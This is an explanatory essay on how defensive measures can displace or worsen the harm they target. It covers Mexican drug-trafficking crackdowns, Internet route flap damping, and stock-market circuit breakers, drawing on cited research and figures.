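To look for effects elsewhere, Dell first predicted where the traffickers would go. She treated Mexico's roads as a network in which traffickers send one unit of drugs to the United States from every municipality that produces marijuana, heroin or methamphetamine, using the cheapest route. In the simplest version, the cheapest route is the shortest one open, and a narrow PAN win closes a municipality to traffickers from the day the new mayor takes office. Mayors took office at different times, so the predicted routes kept changing. A municipality could gain or lose a route because of an election hundreds of kilometres away.

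She compared these predictions with drug seizures in 1,869 municipalities that had no close election. When one of them gained a predicted route, the chance that the authorities would seize Mexican-made drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7.0%. The value of the drugs seized rose by about 18%.

Cocaine comes from South America, enters Mexico mostly along the Pacific coast and generally travels by different roads from Mexican-made drugs. Cocaine seizures did not change when a municipality gained a predicted route for Mexican-made drugs, which suggests that the increase in other drug seizures was not simply due to police searching harder. Dell also reran the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen municipalities closed to traffic. The real estimate was more than three standard deviations above the average from these reruns, so the match between predictions and seizures is very unlikely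 to be due to chance.

Violence also increased along the detours, but the evidence for this is weaker. The chance of at least one drug-related killing in a month rose from 4.8% to 6.2% in municipalities that gained a route. The homicide rate did not clearly rise in the simplest model, but it rose by about 1.9 per 100,000 in a version where traffickers also avoid crowded border crossings. Dell roughly calculates that crackdowns affected violence about thirty times as much where they took place as along the detours. The model fails to predict some detours, so the true ratio is probably lower.

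Dell found no significant change in seizures or killings in municipalities that bordered one with a narrow PAN win. Traffic had moved to the next-best road, which often did not pass through a neighbouring municipality, so a simpler method that looked only at neighbours would have missed the displacement.

Dell could not estimate how much trafficking the crackdowns stopped and how much they diverted. She thinks a large, lasting fall in supply is unlikely, partly because Mexico's share of the US heroin market grew during the campaign. Coca cultivation has shifted in a similar way, though the evidence is only descriptive. It moved to Colombia when Bolivia and Peru destroyed coca crops in the 1990s, and moved back when Colombia did the same in the 2000s. Total cultivation did not change.

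### When closing a road helps the traffickers

In the version of the model with crowding, each trafficker chooses the cheapest route given the routes the others choose. For 15% of the road segments, raising the cost of using the segment would reduce the traffickers' total costs. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968.

In an invented example, eight traffickers each take one load from a valley to the border by a northern or southern route. The northern route starts with a narrow road, where the cost to each user equals the number of loads on it, and ends with a wide road, where the cost is always 10. The southern route starts with a wide road and ends with a narrow one, with the same cost rules. Four loads go each way, so each trafficker's total cost is 4 + 10 = 14.

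Suppose a free shortcut joins the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A narrow road never costs more than 8, so each trafficker does best to use both narrow roads. When all eight do this, each has a cost of 8 + 8 = 16. If the police then close the shortcut, the traffickers divide between the two original routes and each one's cost falls back to 14.

Police who target the busiest roads may therefore waste their effort or even help the traffickers. Dell calculated which 25 road segments police should target if they could triple the traffickers' cost of using each one. The best set she found raised the traffickers' total costs by 17%, and it was not the 25 busiest segments.

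### Captured leaders and divided cartels

Calderón and colleagues suggest that when a leader is captured, subordinates may fight for the position and rival groups may attack while the organisation is weak. Without a leader to discipline them, local cells may turn to extortion and kidnapping. Traffickers may also retaliate against the state, but there were too few data to test this.

The researchers studied 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. They compared the municipalities where this happened with a "synthetic" comparison, a weighted average of unaffected municipalities with a similar record of homicides over the previous five and a half years. The older records did not identify drug-related killings, so they used killings of males aged 15 to 39, which followed the government's later count most closely. The table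 shows the estimated change after a leader was removed. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Males aged 15–39, same municipality | +37%* | +19% |
| Everyone else, same municipality | +34%* | +34% |
| Males aged 15–39, neighbouring municipalities | −2% | −4% |
| Everyone else, neighbouring municipalities | +12% | +30%* |

These estimates are imprecise because so few leaders were removed. The 95% interval for the 37% increase runs from about 7% to 75%. Calderón and colleagues conclude that the increase in the same municipality lasted about six months, but the table supports this only weakly. For victims other than young men, the estimate for months 7 to 12 is as large as the one for the earlier months, only less certain. Only eight of the 18 removals were followed by more than a year of data.

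This does not necessarily conflict with Dell's finding that violence stayed high for years. A capture is a single event, but a mayor can support a crackdown for a whole term, and the authorities may remove several people in that time.

The delayed rise in neighbouring municipalities is what one would expect if undisciplined local cells began to prey on residents. However, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, found that the extra killings after captures were mainly of working-age men, the group most likely to be in the drug trade. Some of the people counted as "everyone else" in the table may also have been traffickers, since the category includes all women and all men over 39.

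Removing lieutenants, who run a cartel's business in a particular area, had no clear effect on killings in the same municipality. However, it seemed to increase drug-related killings in neighbouring municipalities with an airport, port, rail crossing or border crossing. In the government's data, these killings rose by about 52% in the first six months relative to other neighbouring municipalities. Cartels value such places because whoever controls them can smuggle drugs and tax other smugglers. According to the Mexico Violence Resource Project, other research suggests that removing mid-level figures may reduce violence for a short time, and that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them.

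Cartels can also split into rival groups, a more lasting change than a fight over one vacancy. Mexico had six major trafficking organisations in 2007 and 16 by 2011, and Dell reports that groups split over leadership disputes. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* predicts that losing a leader weakens a criminal group and reduces violence for a while, before groups fragment and new ones appear. The predicted lull does not fit the immediate increase in the table. The Mexico Violence Resource Project says that beyond a certain point, further fragmentation may not increase violence.

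Removing leaders has worked better against some political groups. Johnston found in 2012 that insurgencies were more likely to end, and to carry out fewer attacks, after a government removed a top leader than after it tried and failed. Price found that terrorist groups whose leaders had been removed died out sooner. He argued that the strategy works when a group cannot survive without its leader and cannot easily replace them. Cartels attract members mostly with the promise of money, so they probably have plenty of candidates to replace a leader.

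### Simulated arrests in Dutch criminal networks

Researchers can use simulations to study how a criminal group recovers from arrests, since they cannot arrest people at random as an experiment. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot published one in 2014, which Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises. They used four years of Dutch police intelligence and arrest records to reconstruct a network of people who grew and sold cannabis. Each person had a role, such as coordinator, owner of a shop selling growing equipment, or specialist in tampering with the electricity supply.

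The researchers removed people from the network in five ways. Two targeted the best-connected people, two targeted people with valuable roles or skills, and one chose at random. The network then rebuilt itself according to one of three rules. None of the five strategies broke it up, and in some cases it became more efficient. The suggested reason is that the original network may have been inefficient, with no need to improve until the removals forced it to reorganise. Because the researchers wrote the rebuilding rules themselves, the result shows that a network could respond this way but doesn't show how often real ones do.

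The researchers still advised the police to keep up the pressure for a long time. A more efficient network should gradually become more visible, which would help investigators find the people who replace those arrested. New networks were also easier to disrupt than old ones.

A later Dutch study, *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about visibility. Its model, calibrated with police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, simulates people who weigh profit against risk when deciding whether to commit crimes and whom to work with. Arresting people who connected different parts of the network reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. Some interventions increased crime while leaving fewer links between criminals, which would make the network harder for the police to follow. In the model, connections are risky as well as useful,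 so sparse networks do well. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) quotes van Elteren as saying that networks may become "in some cases temporarily more active", and says that no single strategy works best everywhere.

The intensity of enforcement may explain some of these differences. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) simulates drug trafficking groups over five years, using a model based on a group in Naples. Groups that shared information freely and worked efficiently did better when arrests were light, while secretive groups that kept their members apart were more likely to survive when arrests were heavy and came late. Heavy enforcement could therefore leave fewer groups, but ones that are harder for the police to find, though a model based on one Italian case is weak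 evidence for a general rule.

Real operations give some reason to take the simulations seriously. In 2020, French, British and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. Van Elteren and colleagues report that within months the Dutch authorities were seizing huge quantities of drugs in Rotterdam, and that British drug markets soon rebounded to record levels. Nobody knows how large those markets would have been without the arrests.

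### Arrests compared with recruitment

If other people quickly replace those arrested, a government might do better to reduce the supply of replacements. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, made this argument with a model in which a cartel's size changes as follows:

change in members = recruits − imprisoned − killed − lost through saturation.

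Saturation slows the growth of large cartels. The researchers fitted the model to ten years of Mexican data on homicides, missing people and arrests, and to information on relations between cartels. According to published estimates from the Complexity Science Hub, the institute in Vienna where Prieto-Curiel works, the cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members by 2022 and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse.

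The researchers then compared two policies, doubling the rate at which the state imprisons cartel members and halving recruitment. Membership and killings continued to rise with more imprisonment but fell with less recruitment. The Complexity Science Hub says that even if recruitment stopped completely, violence would take three years to return to its 2012 level, which was already high.

Rojas (2023) explains in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* that doubling imprisonment in the model slows the growth of the cartels but does not stop it. Membership is lower than it would have been without the policy, so on that measure imprisonment has a benefit, though one too small to reverse the trend. The result is easy to misread as a backfire because membership is still higher than at the start.

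Rojas also objects that the model's estimate of cartel size is based on an assumption about the share of homicide victims who were members, and that the words "the only way" in the title implicitly justify the government's passive approach to crime. The comparison between the two policies is also uneven, because a government can order more arrests, but halving recruitment is a goal, and the model does not show that any particular programme would achieve it. In an interview with AS/COA, an organisation that covers Latin American affairs, Prieto-Curiel recommended targeted social and rehabilitation programmes and penalties for joining a cartel. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government has continued to present the capture of leaders as a success.

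### Why hot-spot policing has different results

Police crackdowns on other kinds of crime often cause little displacement. Hot-spot policing sends extra officers to the few streets or blocks where crime is most frequent. A review of studies by Anthony Braga and colleagues found that nearby areas benefit more often than they suffer, possibly because offenders do not know exactly where the extra patrols end and so avoid the surrounding streets too. There are exceptions. When Buenos Aires posted police officers at Jewish institutions, car theft fell sharply immediately around them, but Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that some of it may have moved as little as two blocks away.

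The type of crime probably explains part of the difference. A trafficker whose usual road becomes dangerous still has drugs to deliver, and another road may work almost as well. Dell expects less displacement of crimes that depend on a specific location. Someone who steals from drunk people outside one nightclub may have nowhere as good to go, and so may steal less.

A town on a smuggling route is also worth fighting for, because whoever controls it can move drugs, tax other smugglers and extort money from residents for years after the soldiers leave. When patrols drive a thief off a street corner, the thief rarely leaves anything comparable for a rival to seize.

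In Mexico, fewer than 20% of homicides led to an arrest. In the state of Chihuahua, 3.6% of killings in 2010 did, compared with around 67% in the United States. The federal government was arresting people for drug offences, but the states were mostly responsible for prosecuting murder. A gang fighting over territory could therefore attack a rival that federal arrests had weakened, with little risk of being punished for the killings.

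Some of the difference may also come from where researchers measure crime. Studies of hot-spot policing usually measure it in the adjoining streets, which makes sense for offenders who travel on foot. Researchers who checked only adjoining areas would have missed the traffickers' detours, as Dell's comparison of bordering municipalities showed.

Crackdowns on traffickers have not always led to lasting violence. Lindo and Padilla-Romo found that the first major military operations of the drug war did not increase homicides, which suggests that the captures did more harm than the presence of troops. In Baja California, killings rose after a large federal intervention but later declined. The PAN held the governorship and, when the operation began, the mayor's office in Tijuana, which may have made it easier for the authorities to cooperate. In Ciudad Juárez, where another party held both posts,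 municipal and federal police distrusted one another. Durante and Gutierrez, who also studied close elections, argue that coordination between municipalities can reduce drug violence.

Lessing compared Brazil, Colombia and Mexico and concluded that crackdowns are more likely to succeed when the state makes repression depend on how violent a gang is, as the authorities did in some of Rio de Janeiro's favelas. Mexico targeted all the cartels regardless of how violent they were. Under a conditional policy, a gang that attacks a weakened rival attracts more police repression, so it has less to gain from attacking.

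## Suppressing unstable routes on the Internet

In 1993 Internet engineers built a defence called route flap damping. With damping, a router stops using a route only if the route has recently changed too often, and uses it again after a quiet period. Like the conditional crackdowns Lessing favoured, damping depends on how its targets behave. In 2002 researchers showed that it could also cut off a destination that had failed only once, sometimes for up to an hour after the fault was repaired. This happened without an attacker, because the routers' normal search for a way around the failure caused repeated route changes that, a few networks away, looked like the instability damping was designed to stop.

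The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses, called prefixes, that it can reach, and lists the networks that traffic would pass through. A neighbour that receives several routes to the same prefix chooses one, adds itself to the list and announces the result to its own neighbours. A network that has no route left to a prefix sends a withdrawal.

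A route flaps when it repeatedly disappears and comes back, for example because of a faulty cable. Every router that carries the full table of Internet routes has to process each change, so one bad connection makes work for routers all over the world. In the early 1990s this work sometimes crashed them. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan's *BGP Route Flap Damping* (1998), which standardised damping, explains that one router's failure could add to the load on others and make them fail too, much as with the five servers described earlier. In the worst case the failures could continue in a cycle, and engineers had already seen this happen.

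### How damping works

A router that uses damping keeps a separate penalty for each prefix and each neighbour. Every change in the route adds a fixed number of points. Between changes the penalty decays exponentially, so that after t minutes a penalty p has fallen to

p × 2^(−t/H),

where H is the half-life. When the penalty rises above the suppression threshold, the router stops using the route and stops announcing it to others. It accepts the route again once the penalty has fallen below a lower reuse threshold. The gap between the two thresholds forces a route to stay quiet for some time before it returns.

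*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists the default settings of two router makers, Cisco and Juniper. Cisco's routers added 1,000 penalty points for a withdrawal, 500 for a change of path and none when a withdrawn route came back. They suppressed a route at 2,000 points and reused it when the penalty fell to 750. The penalty halved every 15 minutes, and a route could be suppressed for at most an hour. Juniper's routers also added 1,000 points when a withdrawn route came back, but did not suppress a route until it reached 3,000.

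Suppose a Cisco router loses a route three times, two minutes apart. The route's penalty is 1,000 after the first withdrawal, 1,912 after the second and 2,743 after the third, when the router suppresses the route. The penalty halves every 15 minutes, so it takes 15 × log₂(2,743/750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750, when the router can use the route again.

Villamizar and colleagues wanted to reduce the load on routers without delaying updates about stable routes, so they used each route's recent history to predict whether it would be stable. This is reasonable if each change reported to a router comes from a separate event in the network, but a single event often causes several changes.

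### How one failure can look like several

A network that loses its best route switches to the next best one it has received and announces that instead. If the second route fails too, the network tries a third. Engineers call this path hunting or path exploration, and it helps traffic get around damage. After some failures, however, none of the alternatives works, and routers announce several dead paths before they run out of routes to try.

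Mao and colleagues work through an example with five networks, numbered 1 to 5, that all connect to one another. Only network 1 has a link to the destination. Another network, X, connects only to network 5. When network 1 loses its link, it sends a withdrawal to its neighbours. Network 5 still has routes through networks 2, 3 and 4, but these all lead back to network 1. BGP routers normally wait 30 seconds between successive announcements of a route to the same neighbour, so X receives the messages below. The penalties are calculated from Cisco's default settings.

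| Time | Message from network 5 to X | Points added | Penalty at X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | New path: 5, 2, 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | New path: 5, 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 989 |
| 60 seconds | New path: 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 500 | 1,466 |
| Just after 60 seconds | Withdrawal | 1,000 | 2,466 |

X has counted four changes after a single failure, and its penalty for the route is above 2,000. If network 1 repairs its link a few minutes later, X ignores the working route until the penalty has decayed, about 26 minutes after the withdrawal. X has no other route, so its users cannot reach the destination until then. With Juniper's settings, the penalty is still below 3,000 when the withdrawal arrives, but the route's return adds another 1,000 points and triggers suppression. Network operators had agreed to wait for at least four flaps before suppressing a route, but this safeguard does not help here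 because X counts four.

Network 5 cannot avoid the problem by discarding every route through network 1, because a network may withdraw its direct route from one neighbour for policy reasons while still carrying traffic that arrives through another.

The networks nearest the fault are affected least. Networks 2 to 5 connect directly to network 1, whose own announcements have changed too little to trigger suppression, so they use its route as soon as it returns. The harm falls on networks further out, which detect the failure only through other networks' changing announcements.

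### Simulations and evidence from real routers

Mao and colleagues simulated this kind of failure in networks of several shapes. Network 1 withdrew its route once and announced it again 500 seconds later, and they timed how long an outlying network then took to get a usable route. In fully connected groups, this took less than 30 seconds without damping. With damping, it took longer in larger groups, up to about an hour.

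Some changes to the settings shortened the delay, but in a group of ten networks it was still more than 33 minutes. Reducing the wait between announcements from 30 seconds to 5 made the delay longer, because routers sent more updates while they searched for a path, and each update added to the penalties.

The researchers also simulated a small piece of the real Internet that an earlier study had mapped. Damping suppressed the route in 11 of 50 runs. The average delay was 243 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds without damping, but few runs were close to that average. If the other 39 runs took about two seconds, as runs without damping did, the 11 with suppression must have averaged about 18 minutes.

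Being well connected made damping more harmful for the fully connected groups. Later accounts often present this as a general rule, but it did not hold in a pyramid-shaped network. There, the delay rose until there were seven nodes and then fell sharply, and beyond twelve nodes there was almost no false suppression. Messages reached the nodes in a different order in the larger pyramids, which cut the hunting short.

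Tests with real Cisco and Juniper routers, connected in a group of four, confirmed that one withdrawal could lead to suppression. To find out how common the trigger was, Mao and colleagues searched two public logs of BGP messages, each covering one day. They counted sequences, at least four long, in which a route's path kept getting longer before a withdrawal, and found 8,533 in one log and 6,828 in the other. Each sequence could have started false suppression, but only if the receiving router used damping and the route returned soon enough. In the five-network simulation, a route that stayed down for more than 1,600 seconds was not suppressed when it came back, because the penalties had already decayed.

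In the terms used earlier, false suppression from path hunting is part of damping's immediate effect, because routers already hunted for paths before damping existed. Damping also has a response effect, which may be larger. When a router suppresses or restores a route, it sends updates that can add to the penalties at other routers and keep the route suppressed there for longer. Pei, Massey and Zhang (2005) found in simulations that false suppression from path hunting accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single flap, and identified interactions between the reuse timers of different routers as a further cause. Recorded BGP messages already contain path hunting, so running the algorithm on them could have revealed the false suppression it causes. As with a spam filter tested on old spam, this test could not have revealed the response effect.

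### Advice to switch damping off

Mao and colleagues proposed a fix called selective flap damping. When a route is lost, a router usually switches to steadily worse paths, and when the route returns, it switches to steadily better ones. When a route is flapping, the paths alternate between getting worse and getting better. Each announcement would therefore show how much the sender preferred the new path to the previous one, and the receiver would add points mainly when the direction of change reversed. In simulations, this eliminated false suppression in every network shape they tried. It still suppressed routes that were actually flapping, but needed up to eight more messages to do so.

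The proposal required new software at both ends of a connection, and neither operators nor router makers adopted it. In 2006 a working group of RIPE, a forum for network operators in Europe and beyond, advised operators not to use damping at all. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, conclude that "the cure has become worse than the disease". They cite measurements in which a single withdrawal produced 41 BGP events a few networks away, and add that routers had become powerful enough to handle most flapping.

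That conclusion was the judgement of experienced engineers, who had not measured total harm with and without damping. Mao and colleagues had pointed out in 2002 that no rigorous study had measured how much damping contributed to the Internet's stability. The reasoning is still plausible. Damping was most useful when routers were weak, and its benefit shrank as they improved, but it kept suppressing sound routes. A defence that was worth having in 1995 could therefore have been doing more harm than good by 2006, even though nobody had changed it.

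Many operators seem to have followed the RIPE advice. In Tsuchiya's *Service Provider Route Flap Damping Deployment Status Survey* (2011), 13 operators said they used damping and 49 said they did not. Fifteen of those 49 gave the advice as their reason. The survey went to operators' mailing lists and received only 63 responses, so it is a poor guide to the Internet as a whole.

### Raising the threshold

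Switching damping off left the original problem unsolved, since a few routes were still flapping constantly. Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues (2011) measured this in *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*. They modified a Cisco router so that it calculated penalties but never suppressed routes, and connected it to live BGP feeds for a week in 2010. Just 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages, and one prefix had at least 913 updates every hour of that week.

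The researchers then estimated what would have happened with different suppression thresholds. The table gives some of the results from *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014).

| Suppression threshold | Prefixes suppressed | Share of all prefixes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco default) | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.42% | 26% |
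| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

When the threshold is raised from 2,000 to 6,000, the router suppresses 90% fewer prefixes and keeps about two-fifths of the reduction in updates. At 12,000, each suppressed prefix contributes on average about 14 times as much to the reduction as at 2,000.

The higher threshold works because path hunting soon ends, while persistent flapping continues. After a single failure, the penalty rises during a short burst of messages and then decays. In the five-network example it reached 2,466, well below 6,000. But if a route disappears every T minutes indefinitely, its penalty just after each withdrawal climbs towards

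1,000 / (1 − 2^(−T/15)).

This limit exceeds 2,000 if the route disappears more than once every 15 minutes, 6,000 if it disappears about every 4 minutes or faster, and 12,000 if it disappears about every 2 minutes or faster. One drawback of the repair is therefore that a router with a high threshold does not suppress a route that flaps persistently but slowly.

Selective damping would have identified path hunting by its pattern. A higher threshold doesn't distinguish path hunting from other changes, but most path hunting stays below it. An operator can raise the threshold by changing one number, without waiting for anyone else. Severe path hunting can still exceed it. If one neighbour sent 41 changes of path in quick succession, they would add up to 20,500 points, more than any threshold in the table.

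Some evidence suggests that the spared routes were mostly sound. Of the prefixes whose penalty passed 2,000, 68% stayed above it for no more than an hour during the week. Pelsser and colleagues suspected that many of these had gone through a single event, but they did not trace the causes. The distribution of penalties was very similar when they fed the router additional BGP data recorded elsewhere, so the result does not seem specific to one location. However, they studied one router at a time and left the interactions between damping routers for later work. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about the timer problem that Pei and colleagues had found, although suppressing fewer routes should give it fewer chances to occur.

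RIPE reversed its advice in 2013. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) said operators could use damping with a threshold of at least 6,000. The Internet standard of 2014 repeated this figure and recommended at least 12,000 for cautious operators. It also recommended that router makers raise an internal limit on penalties, because under the default settings a penalty could not rise above 12,000. Finally, it suggested a test mode, like the one in the 2010 experiment, to show operators which routes a setting would suppress before they applied the setting.

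Higher thresholds may also make damping slightly harder to abuse. An attacker can create false flaps so that other networks suppress a victim's route, but must create more of them when the threshold is higher.

### Networks that still use the old settings

The 2014 standard advised router makers not to change the default thresholds because doing so might disrupt networks that relied on them, a concern Bush and colleagues had raised a year earlier. An operator who turned on damping without adjusting the threshold would therefore still get a value of 2,000 or 3,000.

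In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020), Gray, Mosig and colleagues were the first to measure how many networks used damping. They made test routes flap from seven sites on five continents for two hours at a time, then left them stable. If a network on the path used damping, the route disappeared during the flapping and came back some time after the flapping stopped. They then used a statistical model to compare many overlapping paths and work out which networks were responsible.

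At least 9.1% of the networks the researchers measured used damping. The true share may well be higher, because the method misses networks that damp only their customers' routes. The researchers checked their results against replies from 75 operators. Every network the model identified as using damping did use it, and the model found 87% of the damping networks it could have detected. Feedback from operators suggested that about 60% of the networks with damping used the makers' default settings, which would be roughly one in twenty of all networks measured. Randy Bush, one of the researchers, still cited this study when the subject came up on a mailing list for network operators in March 2026.

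The higher thresholds were also based on data from 2010, and BGP traffic has changed since. Mosig, Bush and colleagues (2021) report that the volume of updates had grown about tenfold, which might have pushed ordinary routes over those thresholds too. They repeated the 2010 analysis by emulating Cisco's and Juniper's damping, using messages from 25 networks in the first week of June 2020. In slides for a RIPE meeting, the team concludes that the recommended thresholds are still valid and that the manufacturers' defaults are harmful.

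## Halting trade when markets fall

Many stock exchanges temporarily stop all trading when share prices fall by a set amount in one day. This rule, called a market-wide circuit breaker, gives frightened investors time to calm down. But its thresholds are public, so traders who fear getting stuck can sell before the halt, which pushes prices down and brings the halt closer. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and China then suspended it. The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, with much less sign of harm.

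### The case for a pause

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of large companies lost 22.6% in a single day in October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, describes the present rule, which dates from 2012. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

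A halt gives brokers time to call their clients, get new instructions and ask for more margin, the money investors deposit to cover possible losses. It may also help sellers find buyers. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) argued that traders lack important information when large numbers of orders arrive at once, and that a well-designed halt can help the market absorb them.

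Halts can limit the damage from mistakes too. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market that receives erroneous orders for a fixed period. These push the price down, and stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price has fallen far enough, push it down further. The time in which both kinds of order can arrive keeps passing during a halt, so fewer of them reach the market and the price moves less. The simulation does not cover how traders act when they expect a halt.

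An overloaded market may also stop working even when no rule requires a halt. The presidential inquiry into the 1987 crash argued that planned halts were better than "chaos and system failure". However, planned halts don't always prevent large losses. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest cumulative losses, though nobody knows what these countries would have lost without the breakers.

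### Selling ahead of a halt

Suppose a pension fund has to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day. Normally it spreads the sales over several hours, because selling everything at once would drive the price down. But if the index has already fallen 5.5% and trading stops at 7%, the market may shut before the fund has finished, so it sells faster. Other investors do the same, and their combined sales push the index closer to the 7% limit, which gives those who have not yet sold a stronger reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

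Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory of this effect in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. It requires only traders who need to trade and would rather do so too early than not at all, even if none of them panic or have inside knowledge. The effect can occur even when the index falls 6.5% and then rises without triggering a halt, so a regulator who studied only the halts would miss some of it.

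Traders may also race to sell where there is no circuit breaker. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such episodes to bank runs and notes that circuit breakers are the usual remedy for them. To show that a halt caused the rush of selling before it, researchers therefore have to estimate how fast prices would have fallen without the rule.

Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that affects both a main market and a smaller one. Some traders switch to the smaller market, and prices then swing more there and less in the main market. This is displacement, like the traffickers' use of other roads after a crackdown.

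Traders can also exploit price limits. China's exchanges limit how far each share's price may rise or fall in a day. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors pushed share prices up to this limit and sold the shares at a profit the next day. The limit was meant to steady prices but made them rise faster.

### A model with two kinds of investor

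*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a mathematical model of the magnet effect. The model has one share, which pays out at the end of the day, and two kinds of investor, who disagree about how much it will pay. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more of the share. Everyone has the same information, and there are no errors or technical failures.

Let A be what the share would cost if everyone were an optimist, B what it would cost if everyone were a pessimist, and w the optimists' share of total wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price P is a weighted average of the two:

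1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B.

A closure changes this because optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can no longer sell some if the price falls, so a large enough fall would wipe them out. In the model, investors never accept any risk of losing everything, so the optimists must repay all their loans when the market closes. To do so, they must sell shares to the pessimists, who buy only if the price falls to B. The price at closure is therefore B, however few pessimists there are.

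As an example, suppose optimists hold 90% of the wealth, B is 1.5% below A, and the market closes when the price reaches 95. Without the rule, the price would reach 95 only when bad news had reduced A to about 95.1. With the rule, it gets there when A is still about 96.4. News that reduces A to 96 therefore closes a market that would otherwise have traded at about 95.9. (The example keeps w fixed, but in the full model optimists lose wealth as the price falls.)

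Optimists expect this and start to sell before the price reaches the threshold, so the price falls more steeply as it gets closer. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect for a threshold of 5% and an underlying daily volatility (the typical size of price changes) of 3%. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold was 6%, whereas it never went above about 3.2% without a circuit breaker.

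The magnet effect here means an increase in the probability that the price will reach the threshold within a short time, such as 10 or 30 minutes. The increase grows as the price approaches the threshold, but disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly get there with or without the rule. Regulators who choose a threshold using data from before the rule existed may therefore badly underestimate how often the rule will halt trading.

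Circuit breakers also have benefits in the model. Days when the price moves by more than 6% become rarer, although days with a range of 4.5% to 6% become more common. Fewer extreme moves could mean fewer forced sales by investors who have borrowed. If safe bonds are plentiful and the optimists are rich enough to hold all the shares without borrowing, a circuit breaker can raise the price and reduce volatility.

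In the final version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading it stops is risk sharing and how much is irrational speculation. Their model fits day-long closures better than short pauses, because its market does not reopen before the share pays out.

The researchers also tested their predictions on data from 2013 to 2020 for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. These findings fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison with and without the rule, because falling markets are often volatile anyway.

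### Four days in China

China's CSI 300 index, which covers 300 large companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the day. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland institute, notes that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. If Chen's team is right, the rule would probably have caused more suspensions than that, because nobody that summer was selling to get ahead of a halt.

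Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%, which closed the market. On 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The market had been open for less than half an hour, including the halt. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, saying it had amplified volatility. Investors quoted in Gulf Times' *China circuit breaker slammed for stoking volatility* complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together.

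Jian and colleagues compared trading in index futures during those four days with the ten trading days before, because two bad days alone do not show what would have happened without the rule. They looked for price jumps, which are sudden moves too large for current volatility to explain. Jumps occurred in 0.48% of minutes before the rule and 1.60% under it, and their average size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%. Jumps became more likely as the index fell towards the 5% threshold. The researchers found no such pattern in a period without the rule when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt.

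However, the probability of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility did not change near the threshold. The finding about jumps is also based on only ten jumps in the 624 minutes studied under the rule. Jian and colleagues left out everything after the first halt on each day, so their result covers the approach to 5% but not the plunge from 5% to 7%.

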